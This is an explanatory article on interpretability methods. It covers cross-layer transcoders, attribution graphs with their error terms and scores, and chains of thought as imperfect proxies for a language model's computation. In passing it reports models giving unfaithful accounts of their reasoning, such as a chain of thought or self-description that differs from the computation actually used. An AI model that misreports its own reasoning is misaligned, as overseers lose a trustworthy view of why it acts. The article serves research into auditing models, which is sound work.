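# Replacement models and chains of thought as proxies for a language model's computation

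## What it means to explain a model through a proxy

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Anyone with access to the network can read every number in it, but there are billions of them and none is labeled with a meaning, so a person can't tell from the numbers alone why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers therefore often study a substitute that is easier to understand. One common substitute is a replacement model, a simplified network trained to imitate parts of the original, with components that researchers can label in words. Another is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A finding about either substitute may not be true of the model itself, and much of the difficulty is in telling whether it is.

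### From a prompt to the next token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows the computation of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, in the order it happens. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that every layer adds to at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, meaning that it does no processing itself and that the layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

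Each layer makes two additions to the stream. One comes from attention, which moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head gathers from can be separated from what it gathers. This matters because attribution graphs, the diagrams researchers derive from replacement models, take the attention pattern as given and account only for what passes through it.

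The other addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting value through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the outcome back. The values just after the nonlinear function are the neurons. For layer ℓ, the whole update is

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

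After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and a program draws the next token from these probabilities. A run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

A typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features instead. A feature is a learned unit, inactive on most tokens, that researchers intend to stand for a single interpretable concept, such as Copenhagen or being inside an acronym. The paper's largest replacement model, trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features,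 of which about 235 are active on an average token. The label on a feature is still a human guess. Even for addition, where the researchers could check features against every problem in the range, they found that they had mislabelled some features from example texts. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5.

### A text that feeds back into the model

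A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a chain of thought before its answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes this as generating a sequence of intermediate tokens and conditioning on them before answering. This requires no new component, because the model produces each token of the chain in an ordinary forward pass, and the system then appends that token to the input of all later passes.

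A chain of thought helps by adding depth to the computation. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out, and a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, use an example from algebra that amounts to tracking the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles. A chain that records the arrangement after every shuffle turns the problem into many easy steps. Small transformers trained to write such chains solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

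### Proxies and remainders

The original model is the network whose behaviour needs explaining. A proxy is something people study in place of the original model's computation, here a replacement model or a chain of thought. The unexplained remainder is whatever part of that computation the proxy does not account for.

Ameisen and colleagues call their replacement model a proxy for the original. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also uses the word, and treats any interpretation as an approximation of the model's reasoning that "by definition loses information". On that view, explanations normally leave something out, and finding an omission does not discredit the method. An explanation's value depends on how much it omits and whether that includes the part a reader cares about.

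What a replacement model misses is easier to see than what a chain of thought leaves out. When a replacement model fails to reproduce an MLP layer's output, researchers add the difference back as an error term, which appears in the attribution graph as an unexplained node. The graph also omits how the attention patterns arose, and no error node marks that gap. A chain of thought has no error term at all. If something influenced the answer without passing through the text, the text looks the same as it would have without that influence.

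### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction about reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

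An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. A person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

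This applies most obviously to chains of thought, which are fluent and resemble the way people justify themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way of interpreting the model. Attribution graphs raise the same concern. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand to make a graph readable, and they leave readers to verify that the groupings are sensible. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is a test of plausibility. To test faithfulness, the researchers suppress or amplify features inside the original model and observe the effects.

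Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since a single counterexample would then refute nearly every method. They would rather treat it as a matter of degree, and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. Their definition depends on a network's "reasoning process", and they acknowledge that nobody has a settled account of what that is or how to compare two of them. Many tests avoid this problem by assuming that two systems reason in the same way if they make the same predictions. This assumption is too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it describes, though both give the right sum.

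### Measuring the gap

Two quantities recur in the measurements of how far a proxy departs from the original. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, compares vectors inside the network with a reconstruction of them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is the true vector, x̂ the reconstruction and x̄ the mean. Suppose that a single number inside the model takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, and that the reconstruction gives 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the mean, which is 5, add up to 20. The FVU is 2/20, or 0.1, and one would say that the reconstruction explains 90% of the variance. Answering 5 every time would score 1, and a reconstruction worse than that would score more than 1.

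A low FVU can mislead when most of the variance lies in one direction. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features and are closely related to the networks in a replacement model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the single dominant direction. That direction held about 99.9% of the variance, so even total failure on everything else would have added only about 0.1 percentage points to the reported error. Qwen is an extreme case; in Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of such networks, the error outside the dominant direction was about twice the reported error. These measurements concern the residual stream, while a replacement model reconstructs the outputs of MLP layers, where the effect may be larger or smaller.

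The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions, usually the original model's output probabilities P and those of an altered or imitated version, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × ln[P(token) ÷ Q(token)].

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q assigns low probability to tokens that P favours. Suppose that the original model's distribution, P, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, while the proxy's distribution, Q, gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23. Paris is the most likely token in both distributions, so a test comparing only the top choices would show perfect agreement. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping P and Q in this example gives about 0.31.

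FVU does not apply directly to a chain of thought, because the text is not a reconstruction of any internal vector. Researchers can use KL divergence for both proxies, to compare an original model with its replacement or a model's answers with and without an edit to the chain. Neither measure shows whether two systems reached similar numbers by similar means.

### A built proxy and an emitted one

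Someone who studies a replacement model or a chain of thought uses something they can read to draw conclusions about a computation they can't, and those conclusions need evidence from outside the proxy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training rewards good predictions but does nothing to tie either sparse features or chains of thought to the model's computation. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds models with explanations designed in and so has an interest in the alternatives being weak. Its argument also shows only that a mismatch is possible, and the size of the mismatch in practice has to be measured.

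The two proxies differ, however, in where they come from. Researchers build a replacement model after the original has finished training, and nothing they do to it alters the original's behaviour. A poor replacement model misleads the people who use it but has no other effect. Some of its properties also come from its own training rather than from the original. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, only around half of the features in one run had a close match in another, which makes it hard to regard every feature as a fact about the model.

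The original model writes its own chain of thought and then takes it as input, so the chain both describes the computation and is part of it. On MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems, He and colleagues found that erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The drop shows that the answer depends on the text, but hardly shows that it depends on the argument in the order a person would follow it. Erasing the chain may also remove the answer itself, since models given only the opening of a chain did well to the extent that the opening already stated the result. He and colleagues add that none of their theorems about the need for a chain require it to be faithful or even readable.

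Editing a sentence in a chain of thought changes the original model's input, so the new answer is direct evidence about that model. If researchers switch off a feature in a replacement model, they learn only about the replacement, and they have to make the corresponding change inside the original to learn more. But a chain of thought leaves out detail that an attribution graph shows, because the model runs a full forward pass to produce each token and the text doesn't describe what happens inside that pass.

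### Three questions for both proxies

Comparing replacement models with chains of thought requires questions that apply to both, despite their different origins. One question is how much the proxy leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues ask this about their graphs, using the term "sufficiency", and Barez and colleagues ask it about chains of thought when they require an explanation to disclose all the relevant causes.

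Another question is whether the original model uses the information that the proxy includes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a 2026 paper on chain-of-thought reasoning, describes chains that contain enough information to justify the answer even though the model answers directly from the prompt. Features raise the same doubt, because a feature can help reconstruct a layer's output accurately without corresponding to anything the original model computes with.

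The last test is whether the proxy predicts what happens under change. Madsen and colleagues compare the change in an output score that the explanation implies, calculated in advance, with the change that occurs after the intervention. The explanation passes if the two differ by no more than a stated tolerance. This test is essential for a replacement model because the error terms make it match the original exactly on the prompt under study, so agreement on that prompt is not evidence that the two share a method. A chain of thought usually implies only the direction of a change, not its size. If the text attributes the answer to a fact in the prompt, altering that fact should alter the answer.

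## How a replacement model is built and where its error terms come from

A replacement model starts with a transcoder, a sparse network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explained why this helps with tracing cause and effect inside a model. Researchers had been using sparse autoencoders, which find features at a single point in the network. The MLP still sits between a feature found before it and one found after it, so the influence of the first on the second depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a weight that is the same for every prompt.

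That fixed weight can be informative by itself. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate one feature in GPT-2 small, without running any text through the model. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, most of them Polish.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the MLP of layer ℓ reads, and y(ℓ) the MLP's true output. The CLT's encoder computes the feature activations at that layer:

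a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector, and the feature's value is high when the stream points in a similar direction. JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, which leaves most features inactive. The decoder then estimates the MLP's output from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = sum over ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′).

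Each column of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) is a decoder vector, the amount that one feature in layer ℓ′ adds to the output of layer ℓ per unit of activation. A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model has one encoder vector and 16 decoder vectors.

All these decoder vectors make a CLT larger than a set of separate transcoders with the same number of features, but they shorten the explanations. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep strengthening old information for later layers to use it. Separate transcoders represent each round of strengthening with another copy of the same feature, while a CLT can use a single feature for all the rounds. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The shorter path is easier to read, but the original model may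 take the longer one.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to minimise the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over layers and features of tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ × a_i(ℓ))

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the CLT's outputs and the true ones. The sparsity loss penalizes active features. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1, so every clearly active feature adds about the same amount to the penalty, and the total comes close to a count of active features. The term ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the combined length of feature i's decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The researchers set λ and c by hand, and a higher λ leads to fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

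### What the transcoder fails to reproduce

Some of the error comes from a choice to limit how many features are active. Ameisen and colleagues generally aimed for an average in the low hundreds per token, because early trials suggested that this produced graphs people could interpret. Their largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%. Both percentages are averages over layers and a large amount of text, and the error on a single prompt can be much higher or lower.

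The error fell as the CLTs grew, which fits the researchers' view that their CLTs are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model represents. Larger CLTs take a lot of computing time to train. The researchers estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for training AI models.

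Unusual text is another source of error, because a CLT is trained on ordinary text, which contains little of it. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. In the resulting graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that prompted it.

### Swapping out the MLPs

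The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output y(ℓ) replaced by the trained CLT's reconstruction ŷ(ℓ). Its attention layers are unchanged and compute their patterns from the altered residual stream.

During training, the CLT's input was always the original model's residual stream. In the replacement model, its input already contains the errors of earlier layers, so the CLT makes new errors because this residual stream is unlike those it was trained on. These errors can compound from layer to layer, and a single bad reconstruction can make the final output wrong.

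Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model by checking whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of prompts. The researchers drew the prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing the books, and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. One such prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

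This selection makes the 50% figure hard to apply to ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a share of prompts from the Pile. But a random sample would include many tokens that the original model predicts with near certainty, and a replacement model would probably match it on most of those. The sample would also include tokens that the original model gets wrong, where agreement may be lower.

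When the replacement model and the original model give different answers to a prompt, studying the replacement model would explain an answer that the original did not give, so Ameisen and colleagues don't use the replacement model in this form to explain particular answers.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

Researchers use a local replacement model, a version of the replacement model fitted to a single prompt. To make it, they run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the true output of every MLP.

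The replacement model uses the recorded attention patterns instead of computing new ones. With its pattern fixed, an attention head is linear, because it takes weighted sums of vectors from other positions and multiplies them by a constant matrix. Before each layer, normalisation divides the stream by a number calculated from the stream itself, and this step also becomes linear once that number is fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image-generating transformer, fixes only that number and recomputes the mean that normalisation subtracts, because subtracting a mean is already linear.

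The true MLP outputs supply the error terms. For each layer and each token position, the error term is

e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ),

and the local replacement model adds it to the CLT's reconstruction. The result matches the original exactly, as one can check layer by layer. At the first layer both models receive the same token vectors. Attention gives the same result in both because the pattern is the recorded one. The MLP output is ŷ(ℓ) + e(ℓ), which equals y(ℓ) by definition. The next layer therefore starts from the same residual stream in both models, and the same argument applies to every layer after it, up to the output.

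A small example shows how little this match proves. Suppose an MLP's output has only two numbers. On some prompt, the true output is (3, 4) and the CLT's reconstruction is (2.7, 3.2). The error term is (0.3, 0.8), and adding it to the reconstruction gives (3, 4) again. Now suppose that on a changed prompt the true output is (3, 2) and the reconstruction is (2.7, 2.6). The local replacement model still adds the stored error term of (0.3, 0.8), which gives (3.0, 3.4). The first number is now right, but the second is off by 1.4, where the plain reconstruction was off by only 0.6. Adding the stored error term therefore raises the total squared error from 0.45 to 1.96.

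Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make the same point about the transcoders they use to study how models plan: the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. The construction guarantees exact agreement on that input, however bad the transcoder is. If the CLT in the example had no active features and reconstructed (0, 0), the error term would be (3, 4) and the match would still be exact.

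### The nodes and edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position
- error nodes, one for the error term at each layer and position
- output nodes, one for each likely next token.

The open-source program *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs. By default, it includes the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches 95%, up to a limit of ten tokens.

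An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. In words, the edge is how active the source is, multiplied by how much of what it writes reaches the target in a form that activates it. Written out in full, the strength is

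w(s→t) = sum over ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1 of W_dec,s(ℓ_s→ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→ℓ_t) W_enc,t(ℓ_t).

Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers of the two features, W_dec,s(ℓ_s→ℓ) is the vector that the source writes at layer ℓ, and W_enc,t(ℓ_t) is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J maps a vector written at the source's position to its effect at the target's position, summed over every path through the frozen network. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A step through an attention head multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the head's matrix. The formula sums over ℓ because a CLT feature writes at several layers.

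In the earlier example, suppose that the reconstruction (2.7, 3.2) came from a single feature with activation 2 and decoder vector (1.35, 1.6). Suppose also that the target is a feature in the next layer at the same position, with encoder vector (1, 0.5), and that it receives no other input. The connection strength is 1.35 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.15, and multiplying it by the activation gives an edge of 4.3. The error node's edge to the target is the error term multiplied by the encoder vector, or 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The two edges add up to 5, the same input that the true output (3, 4) would have given. The feature, which someone can try to label, supplies 86% of the target's input, and the error node supplies the other 14%.

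In general, a feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the value that JumpReLU thresholds. This threshold is the only nonlinear operation left in the local replacement model. As a result, *DifFRACT* states, the interactions between features are linear only as long as the same set of features stays active. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an answer can't be traced back towards the prompt through them.

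A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. With their default settings, they keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then drop the weakest edges, which typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The pruned graph that a person reads therefore omits some of the explained computation as well as the unexplained part.

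The 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". After pruning and grouping, the graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right initial in the right place, and from those features to others that promote "DAG". Features that are active inside an acronym also raise the score of "DAG".

### Inactive features and approximate labels

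Error nodes represent only reconstruction failures, so a graph with no error nodes could still leave out much of what determined the answer.

The graph shows only active features, but an explanation can also depend on some of the tens of millions of inactive ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a person familiar to the model. When Haiku makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, a good explanation has to include why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and concentrating on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when the researcher already suspects what to compare, but it gives up the main attraction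 of these graphs, which is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

Labeling the features is a separate problem. In a blind test of 50 features from a transcoder for the open model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an apparent pattern in the texts that activated 41 of them. Even when there is an apparent pattern, the label may be broader or narrower than the feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features active on some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT thus reduces the error but can make it harder to find a feature as general as the one a person has in mind. The researchers get around this by grouping related features by hand, which they say probably loses information.

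### Frozen attention

The largest omission is probably why the model attended where it did, since the graph takes the attention patterns as given. In the acronym graph, "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG", and the researchers suspect that "National" mainly affected where the model attended.

Sometimes an output is explained entirely by why the model attended to a particular earlier word. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model said "Sally" because the word had appeared before, but not how the model picked it out of all the others. Models do this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Researchers had worked out this mechanism in much smaller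 models before attribution graphs existed, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards in this respect.

Another example is a multiple-choice question that asks when the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B. The graph attributes this to features on the letter B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found three "correct answer" features that mattered when they intervened on them, but they had to look for them by hand. The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Because the path to B consists of labelled features, the graph can score well even though it omits the step that selected the answer.

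Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. Before the softmax function turns them into a pattern, a head's attention scores have a simple form. The score between a position q that looks for information and a position k that may supply it is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, one can multiply out the product and get a sum of terms, one for each pair. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

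In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token within these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads to do this, apparently because other heads compensate when one stops attending. On the multiple-choice question, the heads involved tended in general to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer.

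The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues needed features at every layer to break up the routes. They tried sparse replacements for the attention layers, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. They then chose sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which puts the original MLPs back between the features of one layer and the next. The edges through the MLPs are therefore no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand, a problem that transcoders had solved. The method also doesn't explain the final attention pattern, only the scores that go into it. Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored low.

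*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space in which the two positions interact into a few interpretable components. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool that breaks down the attention between any two tokens and lets researchers examine a head across a wide range of text. One head in Haiku attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Explanations of individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

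## Measuring how much of an attribution graph is error

An attribution graph shows where its error nodes are, but not how much the output depends on them. An error node matters more when it feeds a feature that strongly affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each node by its influence on the output, summed over every path from the node to the output, and use these weights to calculate two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with inputs to more influential nodes counting for more.

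### Adding up influence over every path

The calculation starts from a table of the graph's edges, with a row for each node that receives input and a column for each node that supplies it. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge, so that negative effects count as much as positive ones of equal size, and then divide each row by its total. In the resulting matrix, A, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another.

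A covers only single steps. Multiplying A by itself gives A², which holds the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B adds all of these together:

B = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forward through the network, so every path comes to an end and the sum has a finite number of terms. If the graph has several output nodes, the researchers average their rows of B, weighted by the probability of each output.

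Take a graph with one token, one feature F, two error nodes and one output. The output takes 0.7 of its input from F, 0.2 from an error node and 0.1 directly from the token. F takes 0.6 of its input from the token and 0.4 from the other error node. The longest path has two steps, so B is just A + A², and the output's row looks like this:

| Source | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Total influence (B) |
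|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Feature F | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Error node feeding F | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Error node feeding the output | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Every path to the output can be traced back to a token node or an error node, because only these nodes have no incoming edges. Their influences on the output add up to 1. The replacement score is the token's share, 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the other 0.48 comes from error nodes.

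The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error, weighted by the node's influence. The output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from F and the token. F has a weight of 0.7 and gets 0.6 of its input from the token.

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.7) = 0.72

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because the edge from F counts as fully explained, even though 40% of F's input comes from an error node.

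This average covers only the two nodes that have inputs. A program might also include the token and error nodes, scoring each as 1 because they have no input that could come from errors. The same graph's completeness would then be 0.82. Completeness scores from different programs are comparable only if the programs average over the same kinds of node.

Influence is a property of the local replacement model, and a node that is influential there may not matter in the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature inside the original model and measured the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. Influence predicted the size of the effect best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. The experiment tested only features, so it is still unknown whether influence predicts the effect of removing an error node equally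 well.

### Published scores

Building graphs takes a lot of compute, so Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their method on only 260 prompts, drawn at random from the Pile. They again left out tokens that were easy for the model to predict or that it predicted incorrectly. The scores, averaged over the unpruned graphs, improved most with the switch from per-layer transcoders to a CLT. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

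The figures that others quote come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". With a CLT of 10 million features, the graph for this prompt has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features give scores of 0.37 and 0.78. In their survey in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give these as general results for the two methods, and infer that 39% of the influence in the CLT's graphs comes through errors. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs representative, but present them as an illustration. The prompt is one of the basic examples they picked by hand while developing the method, and is not in their sample of random prompts.

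On this prompt, the CLT raised the replacement score a lot but barely changed the completeness score. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths have fewer chances to reach an error node, and rough arithmetic supports this explanation. If every node takes 80% of its input from features or tokens, then a path of 2.3 steps, the CLT's average on the Copenhagen prompt, keeps 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60, of its influence free of error. For per-layer transcoders, with 78% and 3.7 steps, the result is about 0.40. Both results are close to the published scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck.

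A replacement model can therefore get a higher replacement score by taking fewer steps, without explaining any one step better. For example, in the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features keep activating each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

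Newer scores for open models are higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for training CLTs, and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores don't show an improvement on 0.61 and 0.80, because the open CLTs seem to reconstruct less accurately than Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model. The CLT for Llama has about a million features, a tenth as many as Anthropic's, and the open CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, while Anthropic's had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. That the open CLTs still score higher suggests that the choice of model and prompt has a large effect on the score. One of the paper's example graphs, with a score of 0.77, is for 'The opposite of "large" is', which is much easier to continue than a random line from a patent. The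 paper also computes its graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a separate implementation of the method, and a difference in which nodes it averages over could account for some of the gap in completeness.

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare methods and to find prompts on which the method works badly, not as quantities to maximise. Draye and colleagues tried training a CLT to raise its replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Reconstruction error remains the training target, as a stand-in for the score.

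### Pruned nodes and grouped features

The graph that a person reads has already lost most of its nodes to pruning. To measure what this costs, Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as error and calculate the scores again. They give one example in detail, the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
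|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17. Removing another 28 lowers it by a further 0.12, more than four times as much per node. The default setting is a reasonable place to stop, but at that setting 30% of the weighted input to the important nodes comes from sources the reader can't see. The score does not distinguish between input that the CLT failed to explain and input that it explained but the program removed for readability.

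Pruned nodes can be counted as error or ignored, and the choice greatly changes the scores. At its default setting, the researchers' pruning rule would keep F and the token in the small graph above and drop both error nodes, because they have the least influence. If the pruned nodes count as error, the replacement score stays at 0.52. If a program instead ignores them and recalculates the shares from the remaining nodes, all the influence comes from the token and both scores are 1. The graph then appears to have no error only because the error nodes were removed.

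Long prompts raise a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and work backwards through the most influential nodes until they reach a set number, instead of building the full graph and pruning it. Unexplored nodes count as error when the program estimates influence. *circuit-tracer* also has a limit, by default 7,500 feature nodes. If unexplored nodes also count as error in the final score, a long prompt may score badly because the program stopped early, not because the transcoder failed.

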